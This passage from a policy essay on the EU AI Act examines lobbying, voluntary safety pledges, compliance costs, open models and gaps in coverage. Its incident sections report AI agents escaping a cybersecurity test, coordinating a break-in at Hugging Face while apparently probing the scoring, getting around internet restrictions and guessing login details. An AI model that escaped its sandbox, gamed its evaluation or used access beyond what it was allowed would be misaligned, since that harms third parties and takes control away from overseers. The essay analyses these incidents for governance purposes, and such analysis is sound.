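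Two of those smaller developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, strongly influenced the change of position. Kohn and van Neerven say that the governments acted under pressure from national AI companies, and that these two feared falling further behind American and Chinese rivals. Meyer (2023), in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, notes that Aleph Alpha had money from SAP and Bosch, two of Germany's largest companies. Cédric O, a co-founder of Mistral who had been Emmanuel Macron's digital minister until the year before, handled its lobbying.

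The companies' interest in the outcome does not make the argument wrong. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2023), Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote that governments ban malware but do not regulate the C programming language just because someone can write malware in it. The comparison is good for a model that summarises documents or ranks job applicants. It is much weaker for misuse by criminals, because a model, unlike a programming language, can supply expertise that its user lacks. When a criminal gets that expertise directly from a developer's model, there may also be no deployer whose "application" the law could regulate. The governments' position was easier to defend in 2023, though, before investigators had documented hundreds of AI-assisted break-ins.

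Some of the governments' allies wanted more than the governments offered. The German AI Association (2023), which represents more than 400 firms, agreed that the law should focus on applications, and it opposed sorting models by training compute. But many of its members build products on other companies' models, and it warned that without proper documentation these firms would carry legal risks they could not manage. It asked for a clear list of minimum requirements for developers.

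### The replies and the compromise

Voss rejected the joint paper within days. He said that even minimal self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information for other companies, which was "exactly what we ask for in the AI Act". If he was right, the dispute was mainly about whether these requirements would be enforceable.

Most critics focused on enforcement. Bareis (2023), in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, asked how a rule could be mandatory with no mechanism to enforce it, and quoted a letter in which AI experts warned the German government that dropping foundation models would be seen as "a historic failure". *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists* (Davies, 2023) reports an earlier open letter to the three heads of government, which argued that companies regulating themselves "may prioritise their profits over public safety". The Future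 of Life Institute pointed out that X, formerly Twitter, had left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation and the Commission could not stop it. It added that model cards had existed since 2019 and were already common, so requiring them would change little.

The Centre for Future Generations objected in *Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future* that the legal burden would fall on small firms that build applications, while the few companies able to create the riskiest models would regulate themselves.

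The compromise the Commission offered on 19 November kept the two tiers, used computing power as the initial measure of systemic risk, and included model cards and codes of practice, but did not mention sanctions. Parliament and the Council finally agreed on a stricter regime for "high-impact" models, according to Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act is coming*.

The three governments lost on the tiers and on the principle of a legal duty, but they got some of what they wanted. Most developers have only the lighter duties, and a code fills in the details. The year between the start of the duties and the first possible fines resembles the observation period in the joint paper, except that the date for fines was fixed regardless of anyone's misconduct. In March 2025, Mensch still considered the Act premature and too focused on technology, but he called regulation "workable" and said that Europe had bigger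 problems (Bertuzzi, 2025). Mistral and Aleph Alpha have since signed the whole Code.

### Promises to the White House

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the models' parameters from theft and reward outsiders who reported flaws. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They gave a company each point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored each company separately, agreed about three-quarters of the time, and settled their disagreements with their co-authors.

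The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Some points were easy to earn. Companies that make no images or sound automatically passed the indicators on marking such content, and every company reported its models' capabilities, which companies have reason to do anyway because it advertises their models.

Protecting model parameters had the lowest average score, which Wang and colleagues give as 17% in one place and 23% in another. The difference seems to come from Palantir, which has no points in their text but full marks in their table. Both figures probably understate what companies do, because companies have their own reasons to prevent theft and to keep their methods secret. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company that scored zero may have protected its parameters without disclosing it.

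The main weakness of the pledge is that a government or a rival could not tell from public documents which companies had kept their word. Wang and colleagues add that nobody knows what the companies would have done without the pledge, and that there is still little evidence on whether mandatory rules work better.

### Promises made in Seoul

The commitments made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 were more demanding. Twenty companies eventually signed. Each agreed to publish a safety framework that defined intolerable levels of risk, and promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below those levels. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight signatories that never published a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names six that had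 not done so, including Mistral. The other two are apparently IBM and Samsung, which signed but are neither among those six nor among the companies that the second paper scored.

Stelling and colleagues assessed the 12 frameworks that companies did publish against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Eight companies appear in both studies.

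| Company | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The frameworks score lower largely because they are held to a higher standard. No company agreed in Seoul to manage AI like a nuclear plant, so a score of 20% does not mean that a company broke 80% of its promise. The study also assesses only what companies wrote, so a firm that writes carefully can score well even if it behaves badly. SaferAI staff wrote the study, and SaferAI campaigns for firm enforcement of the AI Act and helped write the framework of G42, the company in third place.

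All 12 companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. If a company promises to stop when the risk becomes intolerable but never defines "intolerable", outsiders can hardly prove that it broke the promise. xAI put specific capability thresholds in a draft framework but removed them from the final version of August 2025. By then it had released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the draft thresholds. That may be a coincidence, but under a voluntary framework a company can remove such thresholds without having to explain why.

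None of the 12 frameworks promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. The Code of Practice limits such interference, and several of the same companies signed it, so they were able to accept the condition but had not offered it on their own. This is some of the better evidence for the third premise. The study's scoring also supports the premise. A company that copied the best provision on each criterion from its peers would score 54%, three times the median, so a typical framework lacks many commitments that other companies have already made.

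*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) finds that it "often remains unclear" whether companies follow their own safety frameworks, and recommends that outsiders check. At the time, only Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning such reviews.

### A pledge withdrawn, and several pauses

Anthropic's framework scored highest in the study, which assessed a version from May 2025. In that version, the company promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It replaced that version in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is that stopping without a lead adds little safety, because others will soon build the same thing, perhaps less carefully.

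Anthropic can reasonably say that openly withdrawing a promise is better than keeping one it would not honour, and the new policy added regular risk reports. But the old promise mattered most in a close race, which is when the new policy lets the company carry on. Under the old version, Anthropic needed only its own board's approval to change the policy, after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company. As a signatory of the Code, Anthropic still has to justify such changes to the AI Office and may not proceed with a model whose risks it finds unacceptable.

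Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training, and no authority is known to have ordered them to. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reports in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests, says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

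In September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on internet access, OpenAI announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI also released a technical report on the Hugging Face attack, and METR and Redwood Research published their own reports the same day.

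These decisions show that developers sometimes give up time or money for safety without being forced to by law. They are weaker evidence that a law is unnecessary. Nearly all of them followed an incident or a failed test, whereas the AI Act's duties are mostly about finding the danger first. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it quiet. The companies were also under some legal pressure, because the Commission gained its power to fine them in the middle of these events.

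### The argument from competition

Developers might fail to take precautions even if they all wanted to. Suppose two companies each decide whether to spend three more months testing a model before releasing it. The invented figures below show how well one company does in each case, counting both its profits and its share of any harm.

| | Rival tests longer | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests longer | 10 | 3 |
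| Company releases early | 12 | 6 |

The company does better by releasing early whether its rival tests (12 rather than 10) or releases early (6 rather than 3). The rival faces the same figures, so both release early and get 6 each, although each would have preferred the 10 they would get if both tested. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the law fines a company that skips the tests, and the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught is 4. Releasing early is then worth 8 if the rival tests and 2 if it doesn't, while testing is still worth 10 or 3, so both companies test. A company may therefore sincerely support a rule that it would not follow alone.

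A pledge could have the same effect, but only if a company that broke it would be caught and face consequences. The studies of the White House and Seoul promises suggest that neither is likely. Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies' frameworks have them measure the risk of their models relative to what competitors have released, so one company's lower standards can become a reason for others to lower theirs.

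The argument does not apply to precautions that pay for themselves, such as fixing a model whose outputs embarrass customers. A law also changes incentives only for the companies it covers, so a developer that stays out of the EU market can still release early and put pressure on those that sell there.

In September 2026 several heads of AI companies endorsed something close to this argument. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators at once but left the pace to be agreed with others, as one would expect from the figures above. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", as the news agency ANI reported. Days earlier OpenAI had called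 for mandatory national rules. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, implying that the industry did not need to slow down together, and mentioned that Meta had delayed a model on its own over safety concerns.

Leading companies may gain from rules that hold back the companies behind them, so their support is a poor reason to adopt any particular rule. Their support is better evidence of the pressure they are under. Together with Anthropic's change of policy, it suggests that developers are least dependable when a competitor is close. The third premise requires only this, and it would be harder to defend if it claimed that voluntary precautions are worthless.

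### The White House accord

The American government responded with another pledge. On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what the White House calls an Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for AI risk. The accord has no legal force, though NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that Trump described it as "morally binding".

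The contents are sensible and address real weaknesses. Seven of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues read contained nothing on internal audit, and only a few gave the board a clear role. An external auditor with full access could do much of the work that the Code of Practice assigns to outside evaluators. But a signatory that appoints a friendly auditor, or none, faces no fine or order to withdraw a model.

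Meta signed the accord after refusing to sign the Code. Its main complaint about the Code was legal uncertainty, which can hardly arise under the accord because it creates no legal obligations. For the same reason, signing it reveals little about what a company will do when the accord becomes inconvenient. Wang and colleagues had recommended that future pledges define what counts as compliance and require public progress reports. Together, these measures would at least let outsiders see which companies had kept to the accord.

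### Immature methods and revisable rules

A better argument for self-regulation than the one about applications is that nobody yet knows how to measure the risks of an advanced model well, and a law might fix today's methods in place when they ought to change every few months. The joint paper's phrase "un-tested norms" expresses this worry. The study of company frameworks gives it some support, because even the best provisions from all 12 companies, put together, scored only 39% on risk analysis. Tests also become outdated quickly. If a law had required the longest tasks in AISI's collection of cyber tests, developers would now have to run tests that the strongest models always pass. Voluntary schemes let companies try different methods and drop the bad ones.

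The AI Act sets the duty, and a separate Code of Practice covers the methods for meeting it. Article 55 of the Act does not name any particular test, and experts can rewrite the Code without a new law. If a better test appears, a developer can use it immediately and may even be obliged to.

The experience of the past three years is also relevant to the three governments' proposal to observe developers first and consider sanctions later. The Seoul commitments were not the code the governments had in mind, and no governance body existed to check compliance. Still, eight of 20 companies failed to publish the document on which the other commitments depended, and at least six still had not published it well over a year later. By the joint paper's standard, that would have been a reason to start work on sanctions.

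The Commission can revise the compute threshold but had still not done so by July 2026. A code that is easy to revise can also be weakened easily, as the Act's negotiators feared when a draft of the Code made it optional to address many risks to democracy.

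## Cost, competition and open models

Even if developers will not reliably take precautions without a legal duty, the duty could cost more than it is worth. The fourth premise is that lawmakers can limit the duty to a few developers at acceptable cost. European companies have disputed this since 2023, often citing figures for a different part of the Act.

### What compliance costs

There seems to be no sound estimate of what Article 55 costs a developer. The most often quoted figures are for AI systems, the products that companies build on models. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate that compliance could account for up to 17% of an AI system's total cost, and another of up to €400,000 for some types of system. DIGITALEUROPE's *Let’s give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), a joint statement by technology trade associations, gives "well over €300,000"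 for a firm of 50 people with one AI product. Most of that is probably the quality management system that the high-risk rules require, which the Commission priced at about €330,000 in 2021. A firm that sells CV-ranking software may well face such costs, but these estimates don't cover testing a large model for dangerous abilities.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) appears to contain the only itemised estimate of compliance costs for models. The think tank costed Article 28b of the Parliament's version of the Act, the strictest text then under negotiation. It assumed that a developer would need five extra staff at San Francisco salaries for three months to test a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, and a third longer for each tenfold increase in compute. It added the price of outside evaluators and a flat €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The compliance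 costs below are the sum of these items.

| Training compute | Total investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.3% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.4% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The Future Society calls these costs negligible. But at 10^25 FLOP, more than four-fifths of the investment is hardware, which the developer can reuse for its next model. The European Commission's figure is tens of millions of euros. If that means €50 million, the same compliance cost, about €1 million, would be 2%. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, from the law firm Fenwick, puts training at 10^26 FLOP at $70–100 million, which implies $7–10 million at the Act's threshold if costs rise in proportion to compute. Compliance would then add a tenth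 or more to the cost of training.

The Future Society's estimate of the compliance cost is also doubtful. It describes its calculations as back-of-the-envelope, and it made them before the Code of Practice existed, so they could not include the cost of the Code's security measures or its separate outside tests for each systemic risk. At the threshold, it allowed about €138,000 for outside evaluation, or less than €35,000 for each of the Code's four compulsory risks. That would hardly pay for a laboratory trial like the one with 153 novices. The Future Society was also campaigning for stricter rules than the negotiators were considering. On the other hand, it assumed that salaries would be high and that the developer would fail the first evaluation and have to repeat it.

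The law adds costs only where it requires work that a developer would not have done anyway. OpenAI's *A Primer on the EU AI Act* describes testing before release, attacks on its own models by internal and external testers, and monitoring for abuse as existing practices. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, by researchers at Oxford, compares the third draft of the Code, measure by measure, with the published policies of more than a dozen companies. Such a comparison could form the basis of a proper cost estimate, although a published policy does not prove that a company spends money on the work it describes.

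Delay may be the largest cost. If a new model would bring in €50 million a month, releasing it a month late would cost its developer about fifty times The Future Society's estimate. The Code limits this cost by letting developers test during training and release models without waiting for approval. Only the developers know how much time compliance adds, and none seems to have published a figure.

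Cost estimates for American AI laws are no better. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* calls them "notoriously unreliable". Its author then tried asking chatbots to take the role of compliance officers, but that method is hardly more reliable.

I trust the pattern in The Future Society's table more than any number in it. Investment rises more than thirtyfold from the first row to the last, while the compliance cost less than doubles, because documents and test teams cost roughly the same for any developer. The expense will be minor for a company that spends billions on models, even if the true figure is ten times higher, but it might be a heavy burden for a newcomer that has just raised enough money to cross the threshold.

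### What European companies objected to

More than 160 people, most of them company founders or executives, signed the open letter *Künstliche Intelligenz* in 2023, shortly after the Parliament adopted its version of the Act. They included the three founders of Mistral and the heads of Siemens, Renault and Carrefour. The signatories warned that heavy regulation of foundation models, regardless of how the models are used, would burden companies with disproportionate compliance costs and liability. They predicted that innovative firms would then move abroad, investors would withdraw their money, and Europe would fall behind America in productivity.

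The signatories gave no figure for these costs. The Act covers anyone who sells in the EU, which weakens their prediction that firms would move abroad. A developer that moved from Paris to San Francisco would save nothing under Chapter V unless it also gave up its European customers. The threat to investment is more plausible, since investors who dislike legal risk can choose companies that don't need the European market.

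The signatories instead wanted a law confined to general principles, with an expert EU body to put them into practice and adjust them as the technology changed. The final Act comes fairly close to this for the largest models, since Article 55 leaves the methods to the Code. The signatories also accepted that safety tests before release deserved consideration.

The trade associations' statement of November 2023 combined complaints about the rules for foundation models with complaints about the rules for AI systems. DIGITALEUROPE and its allies wanted the model rules limited to transparency, as France, Germany and Italy did, and argued that the idea of a "high-impact" model "cannot be measured and is not future proof". That is a fair objection to Chapter V and its compute threshold. But their cost figure and their complaint about overlap with medical device law were about AI systems, and would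 have been just as strong if the Act had contained no model rules.

In July 2025 more than 45 business leaders asked for a two-year pause in both sets of rules. Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025) lists the founders of Mistral and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs among them, along with Mercedes-Benz and Lufthansa. In their letter, they complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex" regulation. According to Verdict's *EU AI code of practice*, the chief executives of Airbus and BNP Paribas also called for a pause. Mercedes-Benz, Lufthansa, Airbus and BNP Paribas mostly use models, and it is hard to see how an airline would benefit from delaying the duty to test whether a model can help with pathogens.

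Hugo Weber of the software company Mirakl, whose founder signed the letter, told Sifted that his firm was comfortable with 90% of the Act. He complained that it was unclear when modifying an AI system turns a deployer into a provider, and that 27 national regulators would each interpret the law differently. Neither complaint applies to the model rules, which have a separate test for modified models and a single supervisor. Start-ups raised another problem with the high-risk rules that autumn, when EAIF's *Digital Omnibus Simplification Package* (2025) warned that the technical standards would probably not be ready in time.

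Companies' one good complaint about the timetable for models was that the Code, which was supposed to explain the duties, came out only weeks before they began to apply. The Commission kept to the date but gave signatories a year of leniency. Legislators later postponed the high-risk rules, not these duties. Mistral's founders had asked for a pause in early July, but before the end of the month interface's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) counted the company among the Code's signatories. Signing doesn't prove that the duties are cheap to meet, but a company that thought them ruinous would probably have held out longer, as Meta did.

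### Threats to leave, and pressure from Washington

Losing access to American models would be the worst outcome for European firms that build on them. Weber told Sifted that these firms would be less efficient and less innovative if OpenAI carried out its threat to withdraw from an over-regulated EU. OpenAI has since said it is committed to complying with the Act, and it signed the whole Code.

Meta told Axios in July 2024 that it would not release its next multimodal model, which handles images as well as text, in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Mark Zuckerberg, Daniel Ek of Spotify and dozens of others then signed an open letter, *Europe needs regulatory certainty on AI*, warning that Europe would miss out on open and multimodal models. They blamed data-protection authorities, not the AI Act, for "huge uncertainty" about which data developers could use for training.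 The Act's duties for models had not yet begun to apply.

No developer seems to have publicly named Chapter V as its reason for keeping a model out of Europe. Companies may have private reasons, and they can easily delay a European release by a few weeks without explaining why. But the best-known restriction of 2026, on Anthropic's Mythos Preview, applied everywhere and was about the model's danger. Mondaq's *New Era of Compliance in the EU for Large General-Purpose AI Models* points out that limiting a model to vetted users is the kind of precaution suggested in the European guidance.

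The American government has also pressed the EU to relax its rules. Vice-President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. That spring, American officials wrote to the Commission to object to the draft Code, but the Commission published the Code anyway. A trade dispute could cost Europe far more than any developer spends on compliance, and none of the estimates above includes that risk. A hostile government can impose that cost in response to regulation of its companies, however modest the duties are.

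### Which firms the duties spare

Duties on model developers can help small European firms, which mostly build on other companies' models. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, argued during the 2023 negotiations that regulating the dominant models would help such firms innovate. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the Alliance, called a large model a "single failure point", because a flaw in it spreads to products whose makers cannot trace or repair the flaw.

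Large developers could pass their compliance costs on to these firms, but the sums would be small. If a developer spent €10 million on compliance, ten times The Future Society's estimate, and had 100,000 business customers, it could recover the whole amount by charging each customer an extra €100. A small firm would probably pay more than that for an hour of legal advice about whether an untested model was safe to use.

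The harder case is a European company that wants to become a large developer itself. At the end of 2023, The Future Society counted six companies that had trained models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and none of them was European. Mistral is now the most likely exception. InnovationAus' *EU unveils AI code of practice for companies* lists Mistral among the companies that the model rules cover, but gives only OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic as examples for the safety chapter.

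Mistral does not disclose how much text it trains on, so outsiders cannot be certain whether the heavier duties apply to it. In 2024 it released a dense model with 123 billion parameters. By the standard formula, training a model of that size reaches the threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 13.6 trillion tokens, which is less than Meta used for Llama 3.1. So Mistral has either crossed the threshold already or could easily do so. Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and the smaller European signatories may never come near it.

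In most of the European industry, the heavier duties apply to firms' suppliers rather than to the firms themselves. One or two European developers may face the same fixed costs as Google with a fraction of its revenue. Rather than raise the threshold for them, the Commission could lower their costs without weakening the duties by sharing test methods and evaluators through the AI Office.

### The exemption for open models

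Developers who give their models away have no sales to cover the cost of compliance, and the Act partly exempts them. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's parameters, along with information on its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. The Guidelines exclude licences that forbid commercial use or require large companies to ask permission. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 required this of companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so even the small Llama models would not qualify.

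A developer that qualifies can skip the documentation duties and, if it is based outside the EU, does not have to appoint a European representative. It must still provide the copyright policy and the training summary, which may be the harder duties for a volunteer project that has collected text from all over the web.

The exemption for open models does not apply if the model poses systemic risk, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* confirms. The developer then has all the duties of a closed competitor. Neither the Act nor the Code forbids publishing the parameters, but a developer that publishes them cannot count on filters or account bans when it judges whether the risk is acceptable. If tests show that the model, without these safeguards, would give real help with an attack, the developer may be unable to publish it and still follow the Code.

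### What strict duties could cost research

LAION, a German non-profit that produces open datasets and models, set out the case against strict duties in *An Open Letter to the European Parliament* while the Parliament was working on its version of the Act. The letter's supporters include the research network ELLIS and several of Europe's best-known computer scientists. They argue that outsiders can find flaws in a model only if they can examine it, and that small firms need an alternative to renting from a handful of large companies. A hospital or ministry can also run an open model on its own machines without sending private data to anyone. They warn that if Europe made such models too hard to develop, it would become dependent on foreign suppliers and might pass a "point-of-no-return".

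Much of LAION's argument is right. The independent trials and tests of the past two years would have been easier if researchers had not needed a company's permission to use a model without its safeguards. But LAION was objecting to the uniform duties that the Parliament proposed. The final Act has two tiers of duties and an exemption for open models, which is most of what LAION asked for.

The remaining dispute is over a small number of very capable open models. LAION's own letter proposes that "the highest-risk systems" be tested in a sandbox with strong security controls, which is hard to reconcile with publishing such a system before anyone has tested it.

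### A release that nobody can undo

The main argument against exempting the most capable open models is that their developers permanently lose control of them on release. The AI Office can order a developer to withdraw a model from the market, but that won't remove a copy a criminal has already downloaded. Copies of the hacking tool ARTEX, for example, still exist even though the tool was withdrawn.

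Supporters of open models reply that withholding a model achieves little if another developer publishes an equally capable one soon afterwards. This is a serious objection, because Epoch AI found in 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months overall. AISI estimates a gap of four to seven months for cyber tasks, but bases this on two Chinese models, which is a narrow basis for a claim about open models in general. On these figures, any ability found only in closed models today will probably be free to download within a year.

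But by the same figures, the duties on closed models also look less useful if open models escape them. Requiring OpenAI to protect its parameters from theft helps for only a few months if another company then openly releases an equally capable model. The Code already drops its security commitment for a model that is less capable than one anybody can download. The first open release at a new level of capability therefore matters most, because it lowers the precautions that can reasonably be expected of every later developer.

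The value of a few months depends on the danger. The time gives at least some defenders a useful head start against cyberattacks. Even half a year is much less useful against a pathogen, because developing a vaccine or stockpiling protective equipment usually takes longer, and nobody would know which pathogen to prepare for. The evidence that models help people make biological weapons is weaker than the evidence for cyberattacks, but a mistake about biological weapons would be harder to repair.

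I think this justifies making developers of open models test them before publishing, and testing costs little for anyone who can afford to train such a model. I am less sure they should have to withhold a model when the tests are inconclusive, as those for biology mostly are. A developer could first offer the model through its own service for several months, watch how people misuse it, and publish the parameters only if it found nothing alarming. Researchers would have to wait longer than they would like for the published model, but LAION has also asked for public supercomputing centres where scientists could study large models under supervision, and these could give them access to the parameters in the meantime. A hospital that wanted to keep its patients' data on its own machines would have to wait or use an older model.

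## What the duties leave uncovered

Many companies complain that the duties go too far, while other critics say they miss much of the danger. This second complaint concerns the fifth premise, that the duty as written covers the danger and that the authorities can enforce it. The critics point to models still in testing, releases without official approval, AI agents, victims without compensation, and military use. Closing some of these gaps would take a new law, but others need only a better Code of Practice or a regulator that uses its existing powers.

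### Break-ins during tests

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a test run by OpenAI. The test measured how well OpenAI's models could carry out cyberattacks, and it ran with reduced safeguards. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mostly trying to figure out how the scoring worked, whereas Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* describes the break-in as a hunt for test answers.

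Anthropic's three break-ins had a simpler cause, a configuration mistake that left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet. Google disclosed a similar case in September. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), a Gemini model got into three companies' systems after finding information online and guessing login details that it thought were part of the test.

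Nobody had asked for these attacks, so they were accidents rather than misuse. They come closest to the risk the Code calls loss of control. A Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), points out that a person who did the same would have committed several crimes. It also cites safety experts who found that OpenAI's team had noticed unusual communications during tests in May and let the training continue.

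### Does the Act apply before release?

The European Commission told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns its general abilities. A recital that calls for measures throughout a model's lifecycle supports the Commission's position.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replied that the AI Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as "placing on the market". Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* likewise advises that the Act applies to a model's provider only once the model is on the market. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point. Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, takes the exclusion to cover pre-training that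 comes before any use of the model, whereas the Commission thinks the duties begin at that stage.

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing how long the duties last for a covered model with which models they cover, as Pistillo (2025) warns in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. The lifecycle argument answers only the first question.

The developer of Heron, our imaginary model, has signed the Code. If the company releases Heron in Europe, it cannot wait until the day of release to start assessing the risks. The notification rule is good evidence that legislators intended this, because its deadline usually falls before the main training starts, which would make little sense if every duty began at release.

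Suppose the company then tests an experimental version of Heron. The Guidelines treat everything a developer builds from the same pre-training run as one model, so the experimental version has the same status as the one on sale. Of the three models in Anthropic's incidents, two, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, were or became products, and the third was internal. If the internal model came from the same pre-training run as a product, the Commission could argue that the duties covered it too.

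The hardest case is a new model that the company has not released and may never release. Pistillo argues that the Act can still apply if the company's staff use the model for their own work, for example inside a tool that writes code. The tool is an AI system that the company has put into service for its own use, and under Recital 97 a model inside such a system counts as being on the market. The Act has an exception for purely internal processes, but the European Commission says the exception does not cover models with systemic risk.

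There are two obstacles to this argument. The first is that the company's own use must take place in the EU, and an American developer could keep the tool in California. Pistillo suggests that it might be enough if staff in a European office used the tool or its output. The second is Article 2(6), which exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law, which regulates small, controlled experiments more lightly than research aimed at a product. On that reading, the exemption would cover a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study it, but not a model that helps to train the company's next product.

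Pistillo concedes that the boundary is unclear. CERN's particle accelerator is enormous but is still used for pure science, while a discovery from basic research may end up in next year's product. His argument is also weak for a new model that only testers have used. A cyber test of such a model is "testing" in the ordinary sense of Article 2(8), and the Act probably does not apply to the test unless the company later puts the model on the market.

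### Duties without matching powers

Even if the duties apply early, some of the AI Office's powers do not. The Office can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, but a company cannot withdraw a model it has not offered to anyone. Brando Benifei, the Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, told Soares that the Office has the legal powers it needs, but he described them as powers over "dangerous models placed on the EU market".

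The Commission may not be able to evaluate models before release, although Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that it can. The power covers general-purpose models, and the Act's definition excludes models that a company is still using for research before it markets them. A developer could therefore dispute an inspection, as it could dispute the duties, by arguing that its model falls outside the definition.

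An order to reduce a risk would be more useful, because it does not depend on withdrawing a product from the market. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that such an order might cut a model's access to the internet until its developer had fixed the safety problems. He also thought a company could respond by saying that it had shut the model down and was now using another one.

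The Commission can apply its reading to released models and their experimental versions without a change in the law. It could also amend the Guidelines to explicitly address internal use, although they say that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Signatories of the Code have already agreed to continue developing a model only if they find its risks acceptable. A clear duty for a model that never leaves an American laboratory would need a new law, and the EU would struggle to enforce it against a company that sold nothing in Europe.

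This gap matters more for accidents and theft than for misuse, because criminals cannot use an unreleased model unless somebody steals it or gives them access.

### What prior approval would involve

Some critics object that a developer can release a model with systemic risk without official approval, so the AI Office can intervene only once the model is in use.

The alternative is to require official approval, as the EU does for medicines. A manufacturer submits its evidence, and the European Medicines Agency has up to 210 days to assess it, not counting time spent waiting for answers. Approval covers a particular product for particular uses, and significant changes need approval too. An equivalent system for AI would need an official limit on acceptable risk, which neither the Act nor the Code contains. Officials would also need access to the model without its safeguards, and a rule for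 deciding which updates require a new application.

Examining every upper-tier model would take the Office a large staff. Suppose the 5 to 15 companies with models in that tier each released three a year, and examining each of the Code's four compulsory risks took three specialists a month. Each model would then take one person-year, for a total of 15 to 45 person-years annually. These assumptions are invented and probably understate the work. The Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), and they have other work.

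The other drawback is delay. A 210-day assessment lasts about seven months, which is AISI's upper estimate of how far downloadable models trail the best closed ones in cyber ability. By the time officials approved a model, people might be able to download an equally capable one from a developer outside Europe.

EU merger control is a lighter arrangement. Companies must notify the Commission of a large merger and wait, but the Commission normally has only 25 working days for its first review. If it misses the deadline, the merger counts as approved. A similar waiting period for AI models would let officials read the developer's report and ask questions in time to act on the answers. It would help most with the strongest open-weight models, because nobody can recall their parameters after publication. The Office can still intervene later if a model runs on the developer's own servers, so the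 case for making every developer wait is weaker.

A revised Code could require companies to submit the model report several weeks before release instead of on the day. It could not give the AI Office the power to block releases in advance, since a company can decline to sign the Code or leave it. That power would require an amendment to the Act.

### Checking what developers declare

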